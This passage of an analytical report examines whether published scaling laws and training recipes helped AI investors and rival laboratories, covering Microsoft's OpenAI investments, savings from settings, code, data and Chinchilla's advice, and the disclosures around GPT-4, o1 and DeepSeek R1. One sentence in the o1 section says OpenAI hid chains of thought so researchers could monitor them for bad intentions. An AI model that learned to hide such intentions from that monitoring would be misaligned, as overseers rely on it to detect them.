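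An investor who doesn't mind risk can also gain from prediction, because the small runs come before the large one. Suppose a model that takes $100 million to train is equally likely to be worth $180 million or nothing. Its average value is $90 million, so training it loses $10 million on average. If $1 million of small runs can show which it will be, the investor can skip the large run in the bad case and lose only that $1 million, or make $79 million in the good case, for an expected profit of $39 million.

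In both cases the developer can do the small runs itself without publishing them. A published scaling law adds a reason to trust the method, because it shows such curves have held over a wide range before.

### The argument from the researchers who found the laws

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that scaling laws "de-risk" large training runs. They argued that a company can invest a predictable sum in a large model for a relatively predictable return, whereas speculative research often takes an open-ended sum for an uncertain one. They thought this might help people justify the expense inside large institutions. The group included five of the Kaplan paper's ten authors, among them Kaplan and Dario Amodei, as well as Andy Jones, who had warned of an AI overhang in 2020.

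They also described less obvious ways to save money with scaling laws. A developer can check whether a design change still helps as models grow, and drop it if it doesn't. If a bigger model does no better than a smaller one, the developer knows to look for a bug.

Ganguli and colleagues were experts on scaling laws, but they did not cite any investor whom a scaling law had persuaded. Their main evidence was a timeline showing that many models of GPT-3's size were announced about a year after GPT-3. They inferred that developers had a strong economic incentive to build such models and gained considerable prestige by announcing them. The timeline is equally consistent with developers simply imitating GPT-3. The researchers also worked at Anthropic, a young company that needed investors, so they had some reason to present large training runs as sound investments.

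Ilya Sutskever, who has since left OpenAI to run Safe Superintelligence, put the argument more bluntly in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that companies love scaling because it "gives you a very low-risk way of investing your resources". Research is harder to pay for, he said, because a company can only tell its researchers to come up with something. His new company is betting on research, so he had no obvious reason to overstate the appeal of scaling. But he was talking about how companies spend their own resources, and he credited the scaling laws and GPT-3 together with making everyone realise they should scale.

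In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj claims that without the scaling laws there would have been no appetite for spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training runs, but concedes that all this might have happened anyway. The post's main example, taken from Karen Hao's reporting, is a dispute inside OpenAI. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for one language model, and many of his colleagues doubted the idea would work. Scaling results could help him win that argument whether or not OpenAI published them.

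### What Microsoft's executives said and wrote

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that a scaling paper influenced him, and he is probably the funder who matters most. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), a June interview, he recalled getting into AI when he "got excited by" the scaling laws paper. He also said the OpenAI partnership began when OpenAI proposed putting a lot of compute into Transformers. In October 2025 he had told the talk show TBPN that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came to him in 2019 and said that scaling seemed to work. Nadella was vague about when he had read the paper, and he named Amodei and Sutskever as its authors, though of the two only Amodei was an author of the Kaplan paper.

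The dates do not fit a simple version of this story, because Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in July 2019, six months before OpenAI posted the Kaplan paper. Nadella may have read the paper later and confused the two memories. He may also have seen the results before they were published, since OpenAI reportedly had them by the middle of 2019, when the two companies were negotiating. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that the company had to do a lot of technical checking before it could commit. If Nadella saw the curves early, they helped OpenAI raise money without being published. A laboratory can always show investors its unpublished results in private.

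Documents from 2019 give other reasons for the investment. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, describes an email Scott sent to Nadella and Bill Gates that June. Scott admitted that he had dismissed his rivals' earlier AI projects, but he changed his mind when they used their infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. Microsoft had needed about six months to train one of its models, and Scott thought it was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted to do the deal. Microsoft's leaders had therefore learned that scale mattered from what their competitors built.

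Scott and chief financial officer Amy Hood asked the board for the money the same month. Their memo became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the technology news site GeekWire, they cited in it Google's lead and Microsoft's own gaps in experience and talent, and argued that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, needed a customer demanding enough to show what infrastructure Microsoft should build. GeekWire also found in the court files that Hood expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling computing to OpenAI than from the investment itself.

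Nadella testified that he and Scott judged OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches. So they already had at least part of the strategic insight, but they did not think the return was predictable. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI and, as Nadella remembers it, warned that the company would burn the billion. Nadella told TBPN that Microsoft went ahead because it had a high tolerance for risk. He also doubted that he would have committed so fully if OpenAI had not been working on natural language, which Microsoft had cared about since the 1990s.

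The later investments came in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its first $1 billion |
| January 2020 | OpenAI posts the Kaplan paper |
| May 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3 |
| March 2021 | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion more |
| Summer 2022 | Negotiations begin over a further $10 billion |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests the $10 billion |
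| June 2026 | Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting, exceeds $100 billion |

The 2021 deal is the first that the published Kaplan paper could have influenced, but by then Microsoft had also licensed GPT-3 and could see what the model did. Nadella credits the increase in Microsoft's investment from $1 billion to $10 billion to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology that he first saw in 2021. Microsoft also wanted evidence of sales. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that the company's most-cited goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify the next investment.

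Nadella was also afraid of losing control of the technology. In an April 2022 email reported by GeekWire, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft was already preparing its $10 billion investment at the time, so ChatGPT did not prompt it, although ChatGPT was a huge success by the time Microsoft completed the deal. Most of the spending came after the deal, and much of it went on serving customers. The rise in spending after ChatGPT therefore reflects demand for products as well as confidence in bigger models.

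Quartz (2026) reported Nadella's testimony that other investors had turned OpenAI down before Microsoft invested. One of TBPN's hosts knew several who had looked at the deal and could not accept its complicated legal structure, in which a nonprofit controlled a capped-profit company. A more certain forecast of the model's loss would not have solved that problem.

Publication probably mattered more to investors whom OpenAI never briefed. Founders of new companies could not show backers OpenAI's private curves, but they could show them the Kaplan paper and argue that their own models would follow the same trend. Some may well have done so, but start-ups rarely publish their pitches.

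### What a loss forecast leaves out

In the invented example, the small runs forecast what the large model would be worth, whereas a real scaling law forecasts only the model's loss. The investor still has to work out what a model with that loss will be able to do and what customers will pay for it. Even then, competitors with similar models may force the price down.

Particular abilities can be very hard to forecast. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the version with 13 billion and 80% for the full model with 175 billion. An investor who had seen only the small models might have concluded that language models would never learn arithmetic. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to forecasting, where a season's average weather is easier to predict than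 the weather on any single day.

They argue that investors can often rely on a model's average improvement across many uses. The owner of a search engine does not need to know which queries a better model will improve, as long as it improves enough of them. This is more reassuring for a company the size of Google or Microsoft, which has many products to improve, than for a start-up that depends on one application.

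Ganguli and colleagues also tried forecasting performance on a task with obvious commercial value: predicting how people would rate films on a scale of 1 to 5. The typical error fell steadily as the language models grew, from 1.06 for the smallest to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gives an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had reached 0.82. The researchers extended the trend and calculated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, more than 4,000 times as many as GPT-3. A company that trusted this forecast would not have invested in a language model to predict film ratings. The result is good evidence that such forecasts can help investors, but it also shows that a model can improve steadily at a task for a long time without becoming worth buying for it.

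Nadella likes the rule of thumb that intelligence is the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of intelligence. At constant prices, if one step costs $100 million, the next costs $1 billion and the third $10 billion. Each step is as good an investment as the last only if the same gain in intelligence is worth ten times as much. The gains might be worth that much, for instance if a model becomes far more valuable once it can do a whole job unaided, but a scaling law can't be used to determine whether they will be.

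Microsoft's projections for its OpenAI investment were much less certain than a loss curve. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion. That was about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed by then, but Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. Ganguli and colleagues meant the return on training a model, which is easier to predict than the value of a stake in the company that trains it. Even so, Microsoft's largest early investment was plainly a gamble. It paid off, and by October 2025 the stake was worth about $135 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*.

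### Grounds for spending in 2025 and 2026

Executives still cite scaling laws when they explain their spending. In *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Scott called the trend durable and critical to Microsoft's AI platform. In a November 2025 episode of Patel's podcast, a guest interviewer told Nadella that the largest cloud companies would spend $500 billion on capital investment the following year. Nadella answered that the scaling laws "seem to be working" and that he was optimistic, though he thought it was still early.

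But in *Satya Nadella*, an earlier interview from February 2025, Nadella told Patel that he treats Microsoft's revenue from running models for customers as a "governor" on spending. He wanted proof that yesterday's investment was meeting today's demand before he invested more. He also wanted data centres that could both train the next model and serve it to users. Such data centres lower the risk even without a scaling law, because if a training run disappoints, Microsoft can earn money by using the same chips for other work. He expected the industry to build too much, and looked forward to leasing the extra capacity cheaply in 2027 and 2028.

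By June 2026 Nadella thought the logarithm rule "kind of works", but said the industry had perhaps underestimated how hard it is to make models deliver value in the real world. Sutskever had already been puzzled in November 2025 that models did very well on hard tests while their economic impact was far behind.

A curve like the one in the Kaplan paper also gives investors a forecast for only part of the training they now fund. Sutskever said that, judging by posts on Twitter, companies were now using more compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, than for the earlier stage in which it learns to predict text. Patel knew of no relationship for reinforcement learning as clean as the one between compute and loss in that earlier stage.

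## How much a detailed training recipe saves a rival

Cottier estimated that DeepMind and Google gained six months from knowing about GPT-3. He also estimated how much time or compute several parts of a training recipe saved later developers, or would have saved them. Most of these savings are a few weeks or a few per cent of the compute, but methods that make training more efficient can save much more, sometimes at least half the compute.

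### Hyperparameters

A developer usually finds good hyperparameters by training many small models and looking for a pattern. It may then test a few values, such as different learning rates, on part of a full-sized run. A rival who can read the values in a paper skips some of this work. OpenAI published GPT-3's values, and nearly all the developers in Cottier's case studies published theirs.

Cottier estimated that knowing GPT-3's hyperparameter values saves 8% of the total compute cost of replicating a model like it (90% interval 1% to 20%). A researcher at an industry laboratory had told him that tuning takes perhaps 10% of a project's compute, while his own guess was 35%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%. He then halved that, which was another guess, because a rival without GPT-3's values could have started from those of similar models.

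In dollars, he put the saving at $440,000 ($68,000 to $1.6 million). He based this on the cost of a replication rather than the $49 million he thought OpenAI spent on compute, 8% of which would be almost $4 million. He estimated that Meta spent about $6 million on compute for OPT-175B, and 8% of that is $480,000. The small difference from $440,000 probably arises because he multiplied ranges instead of single numbers.

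EleutherAI, a volunteer group, copied GPT-3's settings for its 20-billion-parameter model because it could not afford to search for its own. In his detailed account, Cottier says this shortened the project by two weeks (zero to six weeks), but in his summary for Rethink Priorities he says one month (zero to three months). He does not explain the difference. Either way, the saving is small for a project that took more than a year.

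Some of GPT-3's recipe was also public before GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper cites the Kaplan paper for the rule that larger models can use larger batches but need lower learning rates. A rival who had read the earlier paper for its scaling laws already had that advice.

A complete manual could save much more than a list of settings. Cottier assumed that a project uses about three times as much compute as its final run (with a range of two to five times), because of tests, preliminary experiments and failed attempts. A manual that made all of these unnecessary would then save two thirds of the project's compute. No published recipe comes close to that, partly because every developer has different chips and has to adapt its software to them.

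Experience can provide some of the same savings. One industry researcher told Cottier that a team learning from scratch might use ten times as much compute on preliminary work as on the final run. EleutherAI used only half as much. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, explained that the team had already trained smaller models of the same kind and had probably been a bit lucky.

### Code and data

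EleutherAI worked on its training software for more than a year, starting in December 2020. Cottier's best guess is that the group would have finished two months sooner (with a range of one to six months) if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code. He thought Meta would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). Meta had more engineers and needed about 11 weeks for the whole project. The estimate for EleutherAI is also longer because most of its contributors worked far less than full time.

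Cottier estimated that EleutherAI lost another four weeks (range: one to ten) because it had neither a large enough dataset nor the code to prepare one. It built its own dataset, the Pile, without funding. Removing duplicate text alone took several days. EleutherAI then published the Pile, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B, which may have saved Meta more than a week. Rethink Priorities reports Cottier's estimate that producing GPT-3's raw dataset would cost $660,000, while the compute for an average project of this kind cost about 31 times as much.

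The leading laboratories gain much less from old code, because they have their own. Cottier was 90% confident that code published a year or more after a model speeds up development of the next models from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic by no more than a month. This limit does not apply to new code with an efficiency improvement the leaders lack. Cottier thought such code could matter a great deal, but he found no strong evidence of this in the cases he studied.

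### Megatron-LM

OpenAI never published or explained the software it used to spread GPT-3 across many chips. The chipmaker Nvidia largely filled that gap with Megatron-LM, a free package for training large language models.

Nvidia released the first version in September 2019 with its own 8-billion-parameter model, which it had based closely on GPT-2. A Brown University graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 told Toby Shevlane that, with this code and enough money, a high school student could do the same. In April 2021 Nvidia researchers and colleagues described how to extend the method to thousands of chips. They combined three ways of dividing the work:

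- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer of the network among several chips.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass their results along.
- Data parallelism gives copies of the model different batches of text and combines what they learn.

OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, BLOOM and EleutherAI's model were all built using the code released with the Megatron-LM paper. Sid Black, who did most of the work on EleutherAI's model, found Megatron-LM and a similar Microsoft tool frustrating and slow to extend, but he was glad to have them and called Megatron-LM "really fast". Megatron-LM did little for DeepMind and Google, the two companies that responded most strongly to GPT-3, because they used their own software.

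OpenAI's silence therefore kept this part of the recipe from rivals for about 11 months. Nvidia had a good reason to publish it, since more people training large models meant more chip sales. Nvidia did not release its own model's weights, though doing so would have saved customers the trouble of training a model. A laboratory that withholds a method has to consider that its suppliers may profit from publishing it.

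Cottier could not say how much time Megatron-LM saved, but he estimated how expertise affects the cost of replicating GPT-3. By his figures for Rethink Priorities, a developer with $2 million for compute would need the skills and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them would be enough. Skilled teams waste fewer runs and use more of their chips' potential speed. They also tend to work for companies that own data centres and so pay less for each calculation. Good software can help a team waste fewer runs and use its chips more fully, but it cannot lower the price of chips.

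### What Chinchilla's advice saves

DeepMind's advice on how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text is worth much more than a list of settings. It is part of the recipe because it tells a developer how to train a model, though Cottier calls it an algorithmic insight.

To work out the saving, he put GPT-3's size and training text into DeepMind's formula, which predicts a loss of 2.00. He then looked for the smallest amount of compute that gives the same loss when a developer divides it in the best way. He found that a third of GPT-3's compute would be enough. But he used DeepMind's published constants, before Epoch AI discovered the error in them. Repeating his calculation with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted in 2024 gives a smaller saving:

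| | GPT-3 as trained | Equivalent, published constants | Equivalent, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 15 billion | 41 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.2 trillion | 780 billion |
| Compute, FLOP | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Compute saved | – | 67% | 39% |

The corrected formula penalizes GPT-3's shortage of training text less, so fixing that shortage saves less. For Gopher, the correction reduces the saving from a factor of about four to a factor of two.

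The formula predicts only loss, but at least one model supports the general idea. AlexaTM 20B had roughly the size and amount of training text that Cottier calculated, and it beat GPT-3 on some tests.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that following the Chinchilla recipe reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. Using more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, they also estimated that better training methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months on average, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

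At that average rate, the field takes about six months to achieve a 1.6-fold saving, the corrected figure for GPT-3, and about 13 months to achieve a threefold saving. These times give a sense of the size of the improvement, but they don't measure how long rivals would have needed to find DeepMind's result themselves.

### Savings that grow with scale

A better method saves some developers a larger proportion of their compute than others, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, expresses the saving as a function of scale. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given loss and the new one needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain.

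Gundlach and colleagues at MIT calculated this gain for a developer who switches from the Kaplan paper's allocation rule to Chinchilla's. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale they take to represent 2023, the gain is 3.7. At GPT-3's compute, their formula gives about 11, but GPT-3 itself would have gained less because OpenAI trained it on considerably more text than the Kaplan rule, read literally, called for. The researchers say they do not know which rule many developers followed, so their estimate does not show how much the switch saved in practice. They also used the constants DeepMind published, and with the corrected constants the 3.7 falls to about 2.4.

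They attribute far more of the progress between 2012 and 2023 to another published recipe, the Transformer, estimating that replacing LSTMs with it saved a factor of about 350 at 2023's scale. They extrapolated this figure from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and it depends heavily on small differences in the fitted exponents. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of only 6.6 at nearly the same scale, though their estimate covers all the older designs in their data, not just LSTMs. Both figures are much larger than the 8% saving from hyperparameters. But Google published the Transformer in 2017, so every laboratory that might have copied GPT-3 already had it.

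Most other changes to the recipe saved less than a factor of two each in the MIT group's small experiments. Their gains also overlapped. The separate gains of all the changes, including the Transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the team measured only 7.9 when it combined them. Cottier's estimates for code, data and settings may overlap in a similar way, since a project can often work on its dataset and its software at the same time.

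*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model of methods that favour large scale. In it, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A developer with T = 10 who improves A from 1 to 10 becomes ten times as capable. A developer with T = 1 gains nothing from the same improvement, because min(A, T) stays at 1. The paper also suggests that this pattern may not be inevitable. Researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were building larger models at the time. If they had been short of compute, they might have found methods that help small developers more.

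### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets each developer get a better model for the same money.

Suppose three developers can spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million respectively on a training run, and that training a model with a certain ability costs $30 million. Only the richest developer can afford one. Someone then publishes a method that makes training three times as efficient. The cost falls to $10 million, so the second developer can now afford one too. The richest developer can now train a model that would have cost $300 million before. The poorest can also train a better model, but still not one with that ability.

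A published efficiency recipe spreads existing abilities but doesn't necessarily help followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect the leader to keep its advantage as long as better performance remains useful. If performance reaches a ceiling, as it did with reading handwritten digits, followers gradually close the gap. If an important new ability appears suddenly at a certain level of performance, the leader may be the only one to have it for a while.

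Their basic model assumes that all developers have access to the same improvements and that each keeps its spending constant. They note that in practice the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep some improvements secret. If methods also work better at large scale, as the MIT group found, publishing a method can widen the gap between rich and poor developers.

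Cottier's rough forecast was that Chinchilla's advice would let about ten times as many organisations afford a model like GPT-3, or around 100 more by August 2024. He reduced this to 20 after allowing for the shortage of skilled engineers. Even 20 may overstate the effect of Chinchilla's advice alone, because he based the forecast on the threefold saving, though cheaper chips also made such models more affordable.

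### Recipes published since 2024

Meta's report on Llama 3 and DeepSeek's on its V3 model, both from 2024, describe how the companies built and trained large models with far more compute than GPT-3 required. They cover the network design, the learning rate and how the developers divided the work among thousands of chips. Both companies also released the weights, but a rival could not simply rerun the training.

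*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared what developers disclosed about the first stage of training in 41 model releases, using 24 yes-or-no criteria. None of the 27 releases with open weights but limited documentation provided the training code or enough information to reproduce the data. Their scores ranged from 1 to 10. The other 14, from projects that publish nearly everything, scored between 14 and 18.

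Later releases often disclosed less. Meta's scores went from 10 for the first Llama to 6 for Llama 2 and 8 for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek scored 6 for each of its first three releases in the sample, then 5, 4 and 3. The scores are crude because a report gets no credit for giving only part of the required information. For example, Llama 3.1's report explained the preparation of the training text better than Llama 2's, but unlike the first Llama's, it did not list the sources by name with their proportions.

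Several recent projects publish the whole process. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. The team trained it on AMD chips and released the code, the data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage. The model uses a version of multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method that DeepSeek had used in V3. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss project, also released its code and data, and it built its training software on a modified copy of Megatron-LM. Methods from the leading open-weight models thus reach smaller developers, who often combine them with tools from other sources.

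Even a complete recipe can be too expensive to follow. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Puro-2B* that repeating the training of SmolLM3, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, would cost $719,000. The group, mostly at Tsinghua University, set out to design a recipe that a laboratory with little money could afford. They used gaming graphics cards, did most of the calculations in 8-bit arithmetic, put the better text later in training, and averaged the weights from several points near the end.

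The best Puro model cost about $6,900 to train and came close to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B on Luo and colleagues' tests. A version that cost $4,400 beat the older Qwen2-1.5B. These figures cover chip time in the two training phases, and an investment firm supplied the chips. Luo and colleagues built directly on published recipes, using a network design from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Nvidia's Megatron software. But their best model has only 2 billion parameters and took about 5% of GPT-3's compute. The recipe makes research on small models much cheaper, but it doesn't bring a poor laboratory anywhere near the frontier.

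### Three recipients compared

In this comparison, DeepMind and Google in 2020 represent the rich laboratory that doubts scaling, Meta in 2021 the rich laboratory that makes a copy, and EleutherAI the volunteer group. The times in this table come from Cottier, except for the last column, which uses the range from the corrected to the published Chinchilla constants.

| Recipient | Insight | Settings, code and data | Chinchilla's advice |
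|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory that doubts scaling | 6 months (1 to 18) | Nothing until it decides to scale, then probably about a month | Nothing until it decides to scale |
| Rich laboratory that is copying | Nothing | 2 weeks for code (1 to 6), perhaps over a week for data, and about 8% of compute for settings | 1.6 to 3 times less compute |
| Volunteer group | Nothing directly | About 3½ months in all | 1.6 to 3 times less compute |

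For a well-funded laboratory that doubted scaling, learning that it works probably saved more time than an ordinary training recipe would have. This is uncertain because Cottier's six-month estimate for the insight rests on thin evidence, and the low end of his interval is one month, about what a recipe might save such a laboratory once it had decided to scale.

Meta had already decided to copy GPT-3, so only the recipe could help it. Training OPT-175B took 33 days. If DeepMind had published Chinchilla's advice in time, Meta could have reached the same predicted loss on the same chips in 11 to 20 days, saving two to three weeks. Published code and data would have saved roughly another two to three weeks. These savings are small compared with the 20 months between OpenAI announcing GPT-3 and Meta finishing OPT-175B. Waiting also let Meta use newer Nvidia chips, up to six times as efficient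 as OpenAI's, which saved it far more than any published setting did.

EleutherAI already believed in scaling. Its 3½ months in the table are the two weeks it saved by using GPT-3's settings, plus the two months it would have saved with the code and the four weeks it would have saved with the data. If the settings saved a month, according to Cottier's summary, the total is about four months. It is less if the group could have worked on the data and the code at the same time. But even with the settings, code and data, EleutherAI would have been short of chips, and its finished model was well below GPT-3's level.

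Chinchilla's advice might have helped EleutherAI match GPT-3. EleutherAI used about 9.3 × 10²² FLOP for its model. By DeepMind's published formula, that is almost enough to match GPT-3, and Cottier concluded in 2022 that a group like EleutherAI could by then do so. By the corrected formula, it is only half of what the group needed. Nobody has estimated how long EleutherAI would have waited for twice as many chips, so there is no figure in months to compare with the others. Cottier also doesn't estimate how much GPT-3's fame helped the group find a sponsor.

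The numbers are also too uncertain to show whether the insight or an efficiency recipe saves a leading laboratory more. The two estimates are similar, but the six months for the insight is how much sooner a company built a model, while the 6 to 13 months for Chinchilla's advice is how long the field usually takes to achieve a similar saving. A laboratory that can buy more chips may not wait for the recipe, because it can train the less efficient model on schedule and pay up to three times as much. That was a few million dollars in 2021 and would be hundreds of millions for the largest runs today.

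## Cases in which a laboratory showed the result and withheld the method

OpenAI published both evidence from GPT-3 that larger models work better and most of the settings it had used, so it is hard to tell which helped its rivals. It disclosed far less about GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in September 2024. For each, it published graphs of performance rising smoothly with compute but withheld most of the method. If rivals still caught up quickly, the graphs may have been all they needed.

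### GPT-4's predicted loss

OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Its researchers fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to the small runs, where C is compute, b is negative, and c is the unavoidable loss. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any of its partial results. GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code was very close to the prediction.

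OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This is closer to what customers pay for than loss is, so the prediction gives investors some of the information that a loss forecast lacks. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) falls roughly as a power law in compute, and extrapolated it from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But the method works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

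The graphs contain very little that a rival could use to build the model. Their horizontal axis shows compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much compute GPT-4 used. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 is a Transformer trained to predict text from public and licensed data, then trained further using people's ratings of its answers. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons, without indicating which mattered more. It planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

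Rivals took between nine months and a year to match GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on a set of exam questions called MMLU. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a score of 90.0%, but the model had been given many attempts at each question. Under OpenAI's procedure, it scored 83.7%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 86.8% in March 2024. DeepSeek's V3, whose weights anyone can download, reached 88.5% in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4.

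DeepMind took seven months to surpass GPT-3, whose settings OpenAI had published. Competitors took longer to surpass GPT-4. OpenAI's secrecy may have caused the delay, but GPT-4 was also a much larger project, and chips were scarce in 2023. The case also provides little evidence about the value of showing that scaling works, because ChatGPT had been out for four months by March 2023 and Google and Anthropic were already convinced.

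### The two plots in the o1 announcement

The o1 case is more informative because the graphs showed something most outsiders did not yet know. o1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students. The first plots accuracy against the compute used to train the model by reinforcement learning, and the second plots it against the compute the finished model uses to think about each problem.

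Both compute axes are logarithmic. OpenAI left the numbers off them, but the tick marks show that each covers about a factor of 100. Over that range, more training raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, and more thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore added about 17 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in thinking added about 30. Neither trend had visibly flattened, though neither can continue for long because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

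A rival could learn from this that there were two new and apparently reliable ways to turn compute into better answers, and that the gains were large. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74.4% of the 2024 AIME, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 9.3%. But without numbers on the axes, the rival could not calculate what these gains would cost.

The announcement also outlined OpenAI's method, which was large-scale reinforcement learning that teaches a model to use its chain of thought productively. It included several complete chains of thought as examples. OpenAI showed users only summaries of the rest and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Two years later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the main purpose of hiding the reasoning was to avoid any pressure to train it to look acceptable, so that researchers could monitor it for signs of bad intentions, and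 that preventing rivals from training on it was secondary.

Outsiders had to guess the missing method. *o1 a technical primer* correctly inferred that o1 does not run an explicit search program and that reinforcement learning had taught it to search within its chain of thought. Many groups that tried to copy o1 guessed differently. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branching lines of reasoning as a chess program does, and others had several models work together. These groups had all seen the plots and believed them, but had trouble choosing what to build.

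### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described how the company had trained R1 and an experimental model, R1-Zero, both starting from the version of DeepSeek-V3 that had only been trained to predict text.

R1-Zero's training repeats a short cycle:

1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem, and writes a group of separate attempts.
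2. A program gives each attempt a reward for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. The training algorithm makes the attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. It limits how far the model can move in one update or drift from an earlier version of itself.

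Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The questions therefore have to be ones the model gets right only some of the time.

Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it began to check its work and try other approaches. The answers were unpleasant to read and mixed English with Chinese.

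To fix this, the team trained R1 in four stages. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers. Next they used the resulting model to generate many solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. They added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on the combined set. A final round of reinforcement learning also covered ordinary requests, with other models judging the answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, explains that the stages come in this order because rewards from judging models are safe to use only once the reasoning is well established.

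A longer version of the R1 paper shows what each stage contributed. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to everyday requests.

| After this stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Fine-tuning on readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
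| Final reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The longer version gives R1-Zero a higher AIME score than the 71.0% in the original. The model had almost all of its mathematical ability after the simple training cycle, and the more elaborate steps made it pleasant to use.

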